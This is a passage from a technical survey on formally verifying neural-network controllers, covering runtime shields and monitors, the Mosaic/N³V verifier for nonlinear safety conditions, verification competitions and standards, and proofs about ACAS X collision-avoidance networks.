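The monitor eliminated the crashes, as the theorem predicts. Fulton and Platzer write that their method also produced fewer cases of falling behind, but their table has over five times as many. Overcautious driving apparently replaced most of the crashes. Steady following became more common but still occurred from less than 4% of the starting states. The comparison is a weak test of performance because the ordinary learner still crashed from more than 80% of the starting states after 100,000 steps. Both learners used Q-learning with a table of values, so the experiment did not involve a neural network.

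Later work usually calls this kind of guard a shield. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield as a function that assigns a set of allowed actions to each state. If the agent chooses an action outside the set, it must pick one from the set instead. A controller monitor defines a shield, because the actions that satisfy $M$ in a given state form the set of allowed actions.

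*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes the risk of every action in every state of a small grid world and uses a shield to block the risky actions during training. In one task, where the agent can slip into lava, the shielded agent earned high rewards early in training and committed only a few safety violations. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but violated safety throughout training.

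Many recent shields learn their model of the plant from data, so nobody has to write one down and prove it correct, but the guarantee becomes probabilistic. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026), the shield works with any learning algorithm and keeps the next state inside a safe set with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.001 and nothing else is known, the probability of staying in the set for 1,000 steps could be as low as 37%. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) predicts the next state and bounds the prediction error with a stated probability. Its guarantee also depends on how often a safe action is available.

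*ProSh* (2025) shields a probability distribution over actions by combining it with a backup action. It estimates the danger with a learned function called a critic, and its bound on the expected cost grows with the critic's error. The critic may be a neural network, in which case the safety argument depends on what that network has learned, and someone still has to analyze it.

### What the monitors guarantee when the model is wrong

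The controller monitor checks only the action, so it catches the network's mistakes but can't detect errors in the plant model. Suppose the car's brakes deliver only 80% of the commanded force. In the state above, the monitor permits braking at 22, but the car actually brakes at 17.6. After one cycle the gap is 2.59 m and the closing speed is 23.2 m/s. The car now needs 3.38 m to stop even at full braking, so it will hit the front car at about 11 m/s.

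A model monitor uses the state before the cycle, the action and the state afterward to check whether the plant behaved as the model predicts. For the water tank, the new level must equal the old level plus flow times elapsed time, with some slack for effects the model leaves out. For the car, the model predicts a closing speed of 22.8 m/s after braking at 22, so a measurement of 23.2 m/s reveals the fault if the slack is less than 0.4 m/s. But the warning comes after the cycle, when the crash is already unavoidable.

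Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a prediction monitor, which checks before each action whether the invariant would still hold after the cycle for every deviation up to a stated bound. If the engineer allows for brakes at 80%, this monitor rejects any braking command below about 27 in the example. When the check succeeds, the system is safe until the next cycle even if the plant deviates within the bound. If the brakes stay weak, the monitor doesn't protect the car for long, because full braking no longer preserves $2Bp \ge w^2$ with $B = 100$. The engineer has to use $B = 80$ in the envelope for the fallback to work with the weaker brakes. If there is no limit on how far the plant may deviate from the model, no monitor can guarantee safety.

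When the model monitor fails, Mitsch and Platzer switch to the fallback. Fulton and Platzer instead let the agent choose any action, because the proof no longer shows which actions are safe. They tested this rule by moving the simulated cars 2 units closer together with 5% probability. Between three and seven starting states led to crashes under the learned policies, compared with more than 10,500 under ordinary learning. In a variant, the agent also received a reward for returning to states that fit the model. With a 50% chance of disturbance, the number of starting states that led to crashes fell from 41 to 34, a difference too small to establish much.

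Letting the model monitor switch off the shield is risky if the monitor is too strict. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer found that their highway simulator deviated from their model so often that the monitor would have switched off the shield in most states. They replaced the monitor with a check that the current state satisfies the invariant. This keeps the shield active but no longer tests whether the plant moves as predicted.

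*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), also by Fulton and Platzer, describes another approach. Before deployment, engineers prepare changes to the model that preserve its safety proof, and the system learns at run time how to update the model. This can provide guarantees even if no single accurate model exists at design time.

### The cost of intervention

Prebet and colleagues ran one network in three setups: without a guard, with a VeriPhy-style monitor, and with a shield based on justified speculative control. The network has two layers of 256 neurons and ranks the actions brake, idle and accelerate for a car behind another car. If its first choice fails the check, the monitor substitutes the fallback, which brakes. The shield instead picks the highest-ranked action that passes. The table gives their results over 1,000 simulated drives, all starting in states where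 a crash was avoidable.

| Front car | Measure | No guard | Monitor with fallback | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic | reward | 17.63 | 16.72 | 17.63 |
| Normal traffic | crashes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency braking | reward | 5.44 | 16.47 | 16.47 |
| Emergency braking | crashes | 99.6% | 0% | 0% |

In normal traffic, where there were no crashes to prevent, the monitor reduced the reward by about 5%. It has to allow for the front car braking at full force at any moment, which rarely happened in these simulations. The shield did not reduce the reward. The shielded car idled in 6.3% of time steps, while the monitored car never idled, which is consistent with the monitor being able to replace a rejected action only with braking. When the front car did brake hard, both guards tripled the reward. The effect of an intervention on the reward therefore depends on how good the network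 is in the situations where the guard overrides it.

A larger correction is sometimes better than the smallest one. In the cruise-control example, the fallback brakes at 100 although braking at 22 would satisfy the monitor. A shield that picks the nearest permitted action brakes at 22, but the gap is then 2.61 m at 22.8 m/s, and the car must brake at more than 99 in the next cycle. This delays the hard braking by only one cycle and leaves the car less room if the model is slightly wrong. If the car instead brakes fully for the first cycle, the monitor would permit it to coast in the next.

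Guards can also cause the system to alternate rapidly between commands, which engineers call chattering. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) attributes this problem to safety filters, which solve an optimization problem during operation. Simplex instead restricts the high-performance controller to the fallback's certified region of attraction, so a cautious certificate causes unnecessary switches. The paper proposes preparing several fallback controllers and constructing suitable safe regions during operation. On a path-following robot, this method kept the system safe when faults were injected and protected a learned controller trained to imitate examples. The tests used both simulation and physical hardware.

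*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) mentions an earlier design, Neural Simplex, that also reduces unnecessary switches by having the safe controller pass limited information to the complex one. *Synergistic Simplex* applies this idea to perception, where the learned and safe components can exchange richer information.

### Verifying most states and guarding the rest

A monitor protects the system only if its fallback action is safe. A car can brake, but an aircraft can't stop in midair, and some systems have no obvious safe action. The monitor also needs sensor readings accurate enough to evaluate $M$, or a formula with a margin for their errors. *Runtime model validation for partially-observable hybrid systems* (2021), a patent, describes monitors that account for sensor uncertainty and disturbed actuators. Evaluating a formula is fast, but the network must also produce its proposal within the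 control cycle, and any rule that computes reachable states must finish in that time too. These requirements apply throughout the system's life, whereas a network that passes verification can run without a controller monitor or fallback.

Verification also shows designers where a network is unsafe. The highway network didn't crash in any of the 1,000 normal drives, yet the verifier found 14,917 regions of unsafe behavior. Simulations started from those regions produced 538 crashes in normal traffic, all avoidable by braking. A run-time monitor would have prevented the network from causing such crashes, provided the car behaved as modeled, but it would have revealed each flaw only when the car encountered it. By then the designers may have deployed a network that depends on its fallback far more than they realize.

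The two methods work well together because Mosaic can list all the unsafe regions, which Teuber and colleagues suggest using to retrain the network or build fallback controllers. Their retrained cruise controller needs an emergency brake only at gaps under 8 cm, which verification did not prove safe. Elsewhere in the verified range, the controller monitor would never reject an action, so leaving it out there does not change the controller's behavior. The guard therefore does not reduce performance in ordinary driving.

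This combination requires a network small enough to verify, with inputs that the monitor formula can describe. For a large network that works from images, the run-time check may be the only one of the two that is possible. A list of unsafe regions is also of little use when there are thousands of them, since evaluating $M$ in every cycle is probably simpler than searching the list. Even a fully verified network needs a model monitor if its designers want to detect failing brakes, because the proof made before deployment relies on the same plant model.

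## Can network verifiers check the conditions that system proofs produce?

To prove a network safe before deployment, or to list the regions where it needs a guard, a verifier has to answer the query $J \wedge \neg M$. The invariant $J$ and the monitor $M$ both come from a proof about motion, and the equations for motion under constant acceleration contain squares and products. Most network verifiers accept only linear constraints. Unless this mismatch is resolved, engineers can derive from a dL proof exactly what the network must satisfy but can't check whether it does, so proof reuse remains theoretical.

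In 2024, Teuber and colleagues called verification against nonlinear specifications "a notoriously neglected topic". Two years later, Daggitt and colleagues wrote that most tools still handle only bounds or linear constraints, though some recent ones accept polynomials.

### What the car's query looks like

Multiplied out, the general test in the cruise controller's monitor is

$$2Bp - 2BTw - BT^2a \ >\ w^2 + 2Twa + T^2a^2$$

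The left side is linear, but the right side contains two squares and the product $wa$, which multiplies an input of the network by its output. Knowing the range of the network's outputs is therefore not enough, because the same output can be safe for one closing speed and unsafe for another.

The way the conditions combine "and" and "or" also causes trouble. Specifications in VNN-COMP, the annual competition for network verifiers, have a fixed form, which *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes as disjunctions over conjunctions. Each specification is a list of alternatives, and each alternative is a list of constraints that must all hold. The car's query nests "and" inside "or" inside "and", because the monitor lists several options with their own conditions. Multiplying out the query puts it in the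 competition's form, just as "(A or B) and (C or D)" becomes four alternatives, but the number of alternatives can grow exponentially. Teuber and colleagues counted about 2,400 logically possible combinations for the car and 39 trillion for their hardest aircraft query.

Replacing each curve with straight lines would remove the squared terms but lose precision. To stay sound, the straight-line query has to cover every real violation, so it also covers some actions that the monitor permits, and a safe network can fail the check as a result.

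### Straight lines, tiles and an exact check

Mosaic uses the linear verifier as a component and adds the missing parts. Its implementation for ReLU networks, N³V, uses the verifier nnenum for the network, the SAT solver PicoSAT for the logic and the SMT solver Z3 for the arithmetic.

N³V begins by enclosing each curve between linear pieces. For example, with $B = 100$, the invariant is $p \ge w^2/200$. For closing speeds from 0 to 100, it certainly holds if $w \le 50$ and $p \ge 12.5$, or if $w > 50$ and $p \ge 50$. It certainly fails if $w > 50$ and $p < 12.5$. In between, these linear constraints don't determine whether the invariant holds. N³V gets closer-fitting pieces from an algorithm called OVERT, which has a setting $N$ that makes them finer.

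Mosaic adds these facts to the query as implications and keeps the original curve, so the new query has exactly the same solutions as the old one. It does this once for the whole query, because approximating the two sides of a curve separately would include the undecided band in both, and the verifier would have to analyze it twice.

Next, Mosaic divides the input space into tiles. The SAT solver assigns true or false to each linear constraint on the inputs, such as $w > 50$, and the arithmetic solver discards contradictory assignments. Each remaining assignment describes one tile. Any two tiles differ on at least one constraint, so they never overlap. For each tile, Mosaic then collects all the unsafe output combinations into a single list of alternatives.

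This order matters because the slow step is computing what the network can output over a region. DPLL(T), the standard procedure in SMT solvers, would give the verifier each combination of an input region and an unsafe output region separately, making it recompute the same outputs each time. For the car, 86 combinations remain after the arithmetic solver has removed the impossible ones. Mosaic groups them into 20 queries with up to 10 alternatives each.

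The linear verifier then checks each tile using only the linear constraints. Leaving out the nonlinear constraints can add solutions but never removes one, so if the verifier finds no solution in any tile, the network is safe.

A counterexample that the verifier reports may be an artifact of the straight lines. In the earlier state, the gap is 5 m and the closing speed is 25 m/s. If the network brakes at 50 m/s², the monitor permits it, but the coarse pieces above establish only that a car closing at up to 50 m/s needs at most 12.5 m, so the verifier would report a possible violation.

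To find out whether the violation is real, Mosaic looks at which neurons are active at the reported input. All inputs with the same activation pattern form a polytope, a region with flat sides, on which the network computes one affine function. Suppose that this polytope is the rectangle with gaps from 4.9 to 5.1 and closing speeds from 24 to 25, and that the network brakes at $2w$ there. Inserting $a = -2w$ into the general test removes the network from the question. The action violates the test only if

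$$p \ \le\ 0.09w + 0.0032w^2$$

The right side is largest at $w = 25$, where it is 4.25. Every gap in the rectangle is at least 4.9, so the violation was spurious, and Mosaic can discard the whole rectangle.

If the network braked at $0.8w$ instead, the right side would be $0.096w + 0.004232w^2$, which reaches 5.045 at $w = 25$, so a gap of 5 m would be a real violation. This is the same case, braking at 20, that failed the monitor earlier. In both cases the cars are still closing at the end of the cycle, so the side condition holds and only the general test matters.

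N³V gives such questions to Z3. Each question has one variable per network input, regardless of the number of neurons, so the questions for the car have two variables.

### Why this restores completeness, and what it costs

A linear verifier that works with linearized constraints is sound but incomplete. Rerunning it to find another counterexample after each spurious one would not make it complete, because a region contains infinitely many points and the verifier could return spurious ones forever.

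Mosaic removes a whole polytope at a time, and a network with $N$ ReLUs has at most $2^N$ activation patterns, so the process ends. The linear constraints never exclude a real violation, so every real violation lies in one of the reported polytopes. Checking whether a polytope contains a real violation is a decidable problem in real arithmetic. Mosaic therefore always reaches the correct verdict on a bounded range of inputs, given enough time, and can list all the unsafe regions. One of the aircraft networks passed only because the exact check ruled out false alarms that the linear constraints alone had produced.

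The obvious alternative is to write the whole network as a formula and give it to a solver for real arithmetic. The complete method for such formulas, cylindrical algebraic decomposition, takes time doubly exponential in the number of variables, and this encoding has a variable for every neuron. For a query with $M$ atomic constraints and a network with $I$ inputs, Teuber and colleagues give these worst-case running times:

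$$\text{whole network: } O\!\left(2^{M + 2^{N+I}}\right) \qquad\qquad \text{Mosaic: } O\!\left(2^{M + N + 2^{I}}\right)$$

For a cruise controller with 256 neurons and two inputs, the exponent falls from $M + 2^{258}$ to $M + 260$, where $M$ is a number, not the monitor. The reduced exponent is still very large, and N³V is usable only because most conceivable activation patterns never occur.

The worst-case complexity is still doubly exponential, but only in the number of inputs, $I$. The term $2^I$ is 4 for the car, 64 for a plant with six state variables, and 4,096 for the 12-variable quadrotor that reachability tools have handled. These are worst cases, but they suggest that adding inputs could reduce Mosaic's performance more than adding neurons.

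In the airship experiment, the exact check became a bottleneck. Teuber and colleagues limited the solver to four seconds per region. After 4.1 hours, N³V had listed every region that might be unsafe and confirmed 72 of them with concrete counterexamples. The tool stays sound under such a limit, but it can leave a region undecided, so it is no longer complete in practice.

### The car-following experiment

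The table shows how long N³V took on the two cruise controllers that Teuber and colleagues trained. The larger one, with four layers of 64 ReLUs, appears before and after retraining. Before retraining, about 3% of its inputs led to unsafe actions. In the first row, the linear verifier received no approximations of the curves. The last column shows how many reported regions the exact check rejected as spurious.

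| Linear pieces | 2 × 64 | 4 × 64, original | 4 × 64, retrained | Spurious regions (original) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 65 s | 228 s | 277 s | 5,658 |
| $N = 1$ | 47 s | 87 s | 124 s | 1,889 |
| $N = 2$ | 53 s | 300 s | 70 s | 5,604 |
| $N = 3$ | 92 s | 139 s | 102 s | 1,306 |

Even the coarsest approximation saved time on every network, because Z3 had thousands fewer regions to check. Finer approximations did not help consistently. They produce more queries, and Teuber and colleagues suspect that their changes to OVERT sometimes make the finer pieces fit worse. They ran each experiment only once, so some differences may be noise.

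The comparison with other tools uses the 124-second time for the retrained network. In that time, N³V proved the network safe over the whole range except where the gap is under 0.08. This exception is only about four millionths of the range by area, but it lies right behind the front car's bumper. The proof does not rule out the network driving the car into it, so the guarantee for trips of any length depends on the emergency brake.

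A verifier can check a polynomial, nested condition from a dL proof on a network with 256 neurons in about two minutes on a laptop processor. This result is enough to reject the strongest form of the objection.

### The comparison with other tools

Teuber and colleagues also analyzed the cruise controller with four tools that compute reachable states. They tried several configurations of each tool on a small part of the input space.

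| Tool | Configurations tried | Time | Share of states | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | 4 | 711 s | 0.009% | safe for 0.1 s |
| JuliaReach | 4 | – | 0.009% | unknown |
| CORA | 10 | – | 0.009% | unknown |
| POLAR | 12 | – | 0.009% | unknown |
| N³V | 1 | 124 s | 100% | safe for all time |

If NNV's running time grew in proportion to the share of states it covered, it would take about 90 days to cover all of them for one control cycle, which lasts a tenth of a second.

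The contrast is less clear than it looks in the table. Teuber and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, with the tools from the 2022 ARCH-COMP competition, and a tool's developers know best how to tune it. The 100% for N³V does not count the exempted region. The 124 seconds are for the retrained network, but the other tools' task is described as using the original one.

N³V also started from an invariant that people had found and proved, so it only had to check single actions against it. The reachability tools had to follow the plant's motion without an invariant. These tools can handle some cruise control problems. In the 2026 competition, CORA and JuliaReach each proved a different cruise controller safe for five seconds, starting from large gaps. The "unknown" results suggest that the tools have difficulty when the states include those close to a collision, which a proof for the whole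 operating range has to cover.

Teuber and colleagues also tried using a reachability tool, NNV, to show that no run leaves the invariant. NNV can't represent the curved boundary, so they approximated it with boxes and lines. The proof fails for every network if the boxes extend beyond the invariant, because they then contain states from which a crash is unavoidable. Keeping the boxes inside leaves out the states near the boundary, where mistakes are most likely. With one choice of box sizes, NNV "verified" the retrained network for gaps between 2 and 3, but it also "verified" the original network there, despite known counterexamples. This supports handling the curve exactly, at least for this problem.

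The other comparison was with six general-purpose solvers, which received the whole network as a formula. On both the original and the retrained network, dReal, cvc5 and MathSAT reached the 12-hour time limit, Mathematica ran out of memory, and Z3 and its variant Z3++ returned "unknown" after 8 to 43 minutes. N³V also uses Z3, but it passes Z3 one affine piece of the network at a time, and Z3 then succeeds. This is good evidence that the decomposition is responsible for the result.

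### How large a network can be

Reports of verifiers handling enormous networks usually concern local robustness, which means that a classifier gives the same answer for all inputs very close to a given input, such as a photograph. Most neurons never switch within so small a region, so the verifier has few cases to consider. A controller's safety condition is global, so it covers the whole operating range, where many more neurons can switch.

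Local verifiers can therefore handle larger networks. Teuber and colleagues write that these verifiers sometimes scale to hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, but analyze only a tiny fraction of the input space. They cite a limit of 100 ReLUs for global properties outside control, and about 30 neurons for earlier infinite-time proofs about controllers. Their own largest networks, for aircraft collision avoidance, had 270 neurons.

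Work from 2025 has raised this limit, though not by orders of magnitude. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer analyzed a highway controller with 512 hidden neurons, and the largest barrier function that Vertovec and colleagues verified also has 512. However, the highway analysis produced a list of failures, and the barrier function is a certificate rather than a controller.

In VNN-COMP 2025, seven tools competed on 25 benchmarks. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one, which discouraged guessing. The table lists some of the benchmarks that Kaulen and colleagues describe.

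| Benchmark | Task | Inputs | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | image classification | 150,000 | 138 million |
| TLL Verify Bench | lattice-structured networks | 2 | 17,000 to 67 million |
| LinearizeNN | aircraft taxiing | 4 | 203,000 |
| ACAS Xu | aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 13,000 |
| cersyve | certificates for control systems | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 |
| LSNC-ReLU | stability of a drone | 6 | 275 |

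The VGGNet16 queries change anywhere from one pixel to all the pixels of an image. The two benchmarks closest to a safety proof for a control loop, cersyve and LSNC-ReLU, have the smallest networks in the table. The larger cruise controller has about 13,000 parameters, about as many as an ACAS Xu network. TLL Verify Bench and LinearizeNN have large networks with very few inputs, as do many controllers. The tools can't necessarily solve every instance of a listed benchmark.

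Mosaic can benefit from progress in this field because it can call any complete verifier for linear constraints. It currently uses nnenum, which finished sixth of seven on these benchmarks in 2025. nnenum runs on ordinary processors, while the top two tools, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, use graphics cards. Replacing nnenum would take some work. It can enumerate all counterexample regions in one run, whereas Mosaic would have to call a tool without this ability repeatedly, excluding one region each time. Mosaic's tiles are also polytopes, while α,β-CROWN takes boxes as input.

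### Moving the condition into the network

Another way around the limits of linear queries is to move part of the condition into the network. In the VNN-COMP benchmark ml4acopf, a network predicts how to run a power grid, and the verifier checks whether its predictions satisfy physical constraints. These constraints contain squares, sines and cosines, which the query format could not express, so the benchmark's designers added layers to the network that compute how much a prediction violates each constraint. The remaining query is linear because it only compares these violations with a tolerance. LinearizeNN's condition relates outputs to inputs, so its designers similarly added a connection that carries the inputs through to the output.

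The same could work for the cruise controller. Extra layers would compute a margin for each condition, which for the general test is the left side minus the right side. An "or" becomes the maximum of two margins and an "and" becomes the minimum. The verifier would then have to show that a single number is positive.

This requires a verifier that can bound products as well as ReLUs. α,β-CROWN can, through an extension for general nonlinear functions called GenBaB. Shi and colleagues used it this way to check Lyapunov conditions for plants with up to eight state variables, compared with the car's two. α,β-CROWN won the 2025 competition and PyRAT finished third, and both teams list all benchmarks as ones they entered. Mosaic is therefore not the only candidate for checking nonlinear conditions over a whole region.

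The two methods differ when a condition holds with no margin. A verifier that bounds and splits needs some margin, because its bounds are never perfectly tight on curved functions. On the boundary of the car's invariant, full braking is the only permitted action, and it preserves $2Bp \ge w^2$ with no margin. Mosaic can decide such cases exactly. With bound propagation, an engineer would probably have to leave out a thin strip along the boundary and guard it at run time, as Teuber and colleagues did with the region behind the bumper. But bound propagation isn't restricted to piecewise linear networks, and splitting boxes avoids the doubly exponential arithmetic.

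In 2025, still only a minority of teams were interested in nonlinear conditions. VNN-COMP admits a benchmark to its main track if at least half of the participating teams vote for it, and ml4acopf received too few votes. In LSNC-ReLU, the α,β-CROWN team replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network, which left ReLU as the only nonlinearity.

### A common format, and a test that would decide

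Until recently, a team comparing verifiers on the car's query had no precise common language to write it in. VNN-LIB 1.0 had no formal syntax, and different solvers implemented incompatible variants of it. Matthew Daggitt announced version 2.0 on the vnn-list mailing list in December 2025.

The grammar in *VNN-LIB 2.0* lets "and" and "or" nest to any depth, allows products of variables, and lets one constraint mention both inputs and outputs. It can therefore express the query $J \wedge \neg M$. It has no "not", but one can push the negation inward until it only changes "greater than" to "at most". LinearizeNN would no longer need its extra connection. The grammar lacks sines and cosines, so ml4acopf would still need its extra layers. Queries also cannot refer to a network's gradient, which continuous-time barrier certificates require, although the standard's developers have received a proposal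 for this.

Tools may be unable to solve a query that engineers can write in VNN-LIB 2.0. The standard lets a solver declare which features it supports, so a tool can adopt the format without supporting nonlinear arithmetic. This makes adoption easier, but it also makes support for VNN-LIB 2.0 little evidence that a tool can check a monitor.

The format also requires the user to state each query's number type. A query over floating-point types concerns the network as a computer runs it. A query over the type "real" lets the solver treat the network as an exact mathematical function, and the user accepts that rounding may make the result wrong for the deployed network. Mosaic's completeness theorem is about such exact functions.

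The developers of VNN-LIB 2.0 planned to have benchmarks in the new format at VNN-COMP 2026. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced the competition for July 24 and 25 in Lisbon. Such a competition is the right place to settle the rest of the dispute, because the organizers run all the tools on hardware of equal cost and each team tunes its own tool. A suitable benchmark would use unsimplified monitors and invariants from published dL proofs and cover the full operating range. It would vary the size of the networks from a few hundred neurons to several thousand and, separately, the number of inputs from two to a dozen. Any region a tool left out would count against its coverage.

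Mosaic or a bound-propagation tool would answer the objection about nonlinear conditions if it could verify networks with thousands of neurons and six or more inputs within a few hours. If every tool timed out soon after 500 neurons or three inputs, proof reuse would remain limited to small controllers with few sensors. The results so far don't favor either outcome, because the car has only two inputs and nobody has published a test that increases the number of inputs while keeping everything else the same.

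## Aircraft collision avoidance: what each kind of analysis found

Aircraft collision avoidance is the only application that both traditions have studied for about a decade. Logicians have proved in dL which pilot advisories are safe, and developers of network verifiers have used the same family of systems as a benchmark since 2017. The networks have three to five inputs, which makes them a harder test than the two-input cruise controller.

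### A table and its compressed copies

ACAS X is a family of collision-avoidance systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration is developing to succeed TCAS, which dates from the 1970s. TCAS has prevented several mid-air collisions, but in 2002 two airplanes collided near Überlingen although both had received TCAS instructions. ACAS X tracks nearby aircraft and, when it predicts a conflict, issues an advisory such as "climb at 1,500 ft/min or more". It is designed to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other.

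*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) describes how the designers compute the advisories. The designers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities. A near collision gets a large negative score and an alert gets a small negative one. Dynamic programming then computes the expected total score of every action at each point on a grid of states. In flight, the software interpolates between grid points and, with some additional heuristics, picks the action with the best score. Because the optimization balances collisions against unnecessary alerts, it does not rule out collisions.

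According to Julian and Kochenderfer's *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), ACAS X represents its logic as this table, and neural networks have been proposed for avionics hardware with too little memory to hold it. The published analyses cover three sets of these research networks.

| Networks | Advisories | Number of networks | Hidden layers × neurons |
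|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, early prototype | turns, for unmanned aircraft | 45 | 6 × 50 |
| VerticalCAS (VCAS) | climb or descend | 9 | 6 × 45, or 5 × 25 in a later version |
| HorizontalCAS (HCAS) | turns | 40 | 5 × 25 |

Each set contains a separate network for each previous advisory, so that the system can avoid contradicting its earlier advice. The two sets for turns also have separate networks for different times until the aircraft lose vertical separation. VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS are open-source imitations of early ACAS X designs. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, state that VerticalCAS is not the system that aircraft will carry. Papers sometimes fail to distinguish the networks from the real system. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020),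 for example, describes ACAS Xu itself as a collection of 45 networks. A collision caused by one of these networks is evidence about the network, which is a compressed copy of a table, and does not by itself show a fault in the table.

### A proved envelope exposes unsafe advisories in the table

Analysis began with the table itself. Cleaveland and colleagues consider verifying it directly infeasible, because its 29,212,664 interpolation regions in five dimensions lead to at least half a trillion cases. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues instead used dL to prove which advisories are safe in which states, regardless of the software that issues them.

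Their condition comes from the worst pilot who still obeys. An advisory to climb has a target rate $v_{lo}$ and a minimum acceleration $a_{lo}$, which is a quarter of gravity for ordinary advisories and a third for strengthened ones. If the ownship (the aircraft carrying the system) now climbs at rate $v$, below the target, the least compliant flight path reaches this height after $t$ seconds:

$$h(t) = \begin{cases} vt + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{lo}t^2 & \text{until the climb rate reaches } v_{lo} \\[4pt] v_{lo}t - \dfrac{(v_{lo}-v)^2}{2a_{lo}} & \text{afterwards} \end{cases}$$

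Suppose that both aircraft are flying level at the same altitude and will lose horizontal separation in 5 seconds. If the advisory is to climb at 1,500 ft/min (25 ft/s), the ownship rises at least $125 - 39 = 86$ ft in that time. This is less than the required 100 ft, so the advisory is unsafe. If the advisory is to climb at 2,500 ft/min with the stronger acceleration, the ownship rises at least 127 ft, so the advisory is safe. Both figures assume that the pilot reacts at once. The pilot may also climb faster than the advisory requires, which only increases the separation in this encounter.

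*Refactoring-as-Propositions (2026)* gives the safety theorem in this form, where $L$ means that the current advisory is safe to follow without any later advisory:

$$(\text{init} \wedge L) \to [((\text{advisory};\ ?L\ \cup\ \text{skip});\ \text{acc};\ \text{motion})^*]\ \text{nocol}$$

In each cycle, the system either issues a new advisory that satisfies $L$ or keeps the old one. The pilot then chooses an acceleration and the aircraft move. The original proof used two formulas for $L$, one describing the flight paths and one explicit enough to compute with. The two are equivalent only under certain conditions, so Jeannin and colleagues had to transfer the safety result from one model to the other by hand. The 2026 paper uses this step as a test case for proved refactoring of hybrid models.

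Jeannin and colleagues compared their theorem with the then-current version of ACAS X and found cases where the table's advisory conflicted with the theorem. They call this an initial examination, and it did not measure how often such conflicts occur. A conflict doesn't have to end in a collision, because the system can issue a better advisory a second later. Their longer paper, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), therefore extends the proof to encounters in which the system issues further advisories after the first.

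Both proofs assume that the intruder flies in a straight line. Cleaveland and colleagues removed this assumption by treating the encounter as a game in which the intruder chooses its own maneuvers within stated limits. They proved that the ownship has a winning strategy from every state in a smaller safe region. Some limit on the intruder is necessary because no strategy can guarantee escape from a strictly more maneuverable intruder.

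### Why sensible advisories don't add up to safe flight

Katz and colleagues published the first widely used checks of the ACAS Xu networks in 2017, along with their solver Reluplex. One of their properties requires the network to command a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Another kind of property requires it to advise a strong right turn when the intruder comes from the left. Julian and Kochenderfer call these "only sanity checks".

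A network could satisfy the first property in every cycle by alternating between one-second left turns and equally sharp one-second right turns, while the aircraft flew on toward the intruder. A network that turns consistently may still turn too late for the aircraft's speed. A longer list of such properties doesn't solve the problem unless the list is derived from the motion of the two aircraft.

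Julian, Sharma, Jeannin and Kochenderfer did this for the vertical networks in 2019, using the regions from the dL proof. Because the system issues a new advisory every second, they required a weaker condition than $L$. They call an advisory *safeable* if, after the pilot has followed it for one second, the strongest climb or the strongest descent can still prevent a near collision. The solver then searched for states in which a network gives an advisory that isn't safeable even though a safeable one is available.

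Reluplex accepts only linear constraints, but the edges of these regions are parabolas, so the team replaced the curves with straight segments chosen to enlarge the unsafe region. They also assumed the worst climb rate within each band of 2 ft/s. The networks don't receive the horizontal closing speed, so the team assumed that the aircraft might never regain horizontal separation once they had lost it. Some of the counterexamples may therefore be false alarms.

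The solver ran 42,032 queries in 11 hours and found counterexamples for 3,957 of them (9.4%). Most of the counterexamples involved "clear of conflict", the message that no action is needed. When the previous message was "clear of conflict", the counterexamples clustered around 7 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation.

### Closed-loop proofs for smaller networks

Later the same year, Julian and Kochenderfer analyzed networks and aircraft together. They trained smaller vertical networks, with five layers of 25 neurons, for intruders in level flight. These networks compressed a 1.22 GB table to 103 KB and gave the same advisory as the table 94.9% of the time.

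The analysis divided the states into 653,600 cells and used a verifier to find every advisory that each network could give anywhere in each cell. This took 52.5 million queries but only 5.5 CPU-hours. The analysis started from the cells where alerts begin, computed which cells the aircraft could reach one second later under any of those advisories, and repeated the step. It allowed intruders to enter at the highest or lowest altitude at any time. The reachable set stopped changing 29 seconds after the loss of horizontal separation and contained no near collisions, so the result holds for all time.

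The guarantee depends on how closely the pilot follows the advisory. In the strictest model, the pilot responds to an ordinary advisory with an acceleration of exactly 12.2 ft/s², and the aircraft are at least 390 ft apart vertically when horizontal separation is lost. Allowing the acceleration to vary by ±5 ft/s² reduces the proved separation to 101 ft, which is barely enough. At ±6 ft/s² the proof fails, though perhaps only because the use of cells overestimates what the aircraft can do.

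The proof also failed with a pilot delay of three seconds, because the delayed pilot can remain one reversal behind the network's advice until the aircraft meet. If the intruder is slightly above, the network advises a descent, but a pilot still following an earlier advisory climbs past the intruder, and the network then reverses its advice. When Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule that blocks a second reversal, the proof succeeded even with the delay.

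The turning networks took much more computation to verify. HorizontalCAS required 74.1 million cells, 14.8 billion queries and 227 CPU-hours, even with both aircraft at fixed speeds of 200 and 185 ft/s. The proof guaranteed a separation of 1,046 ft, but only for exact turn rates and an intruder that never turns. It failed when turn rates were allowed to vary slightly. For a retrained set of networks that alerts more often, the proof held with deviations of 0.2 degrees per second. The method could not prove safety when the aircraft had equal speeds or when there were position errors of 5%.

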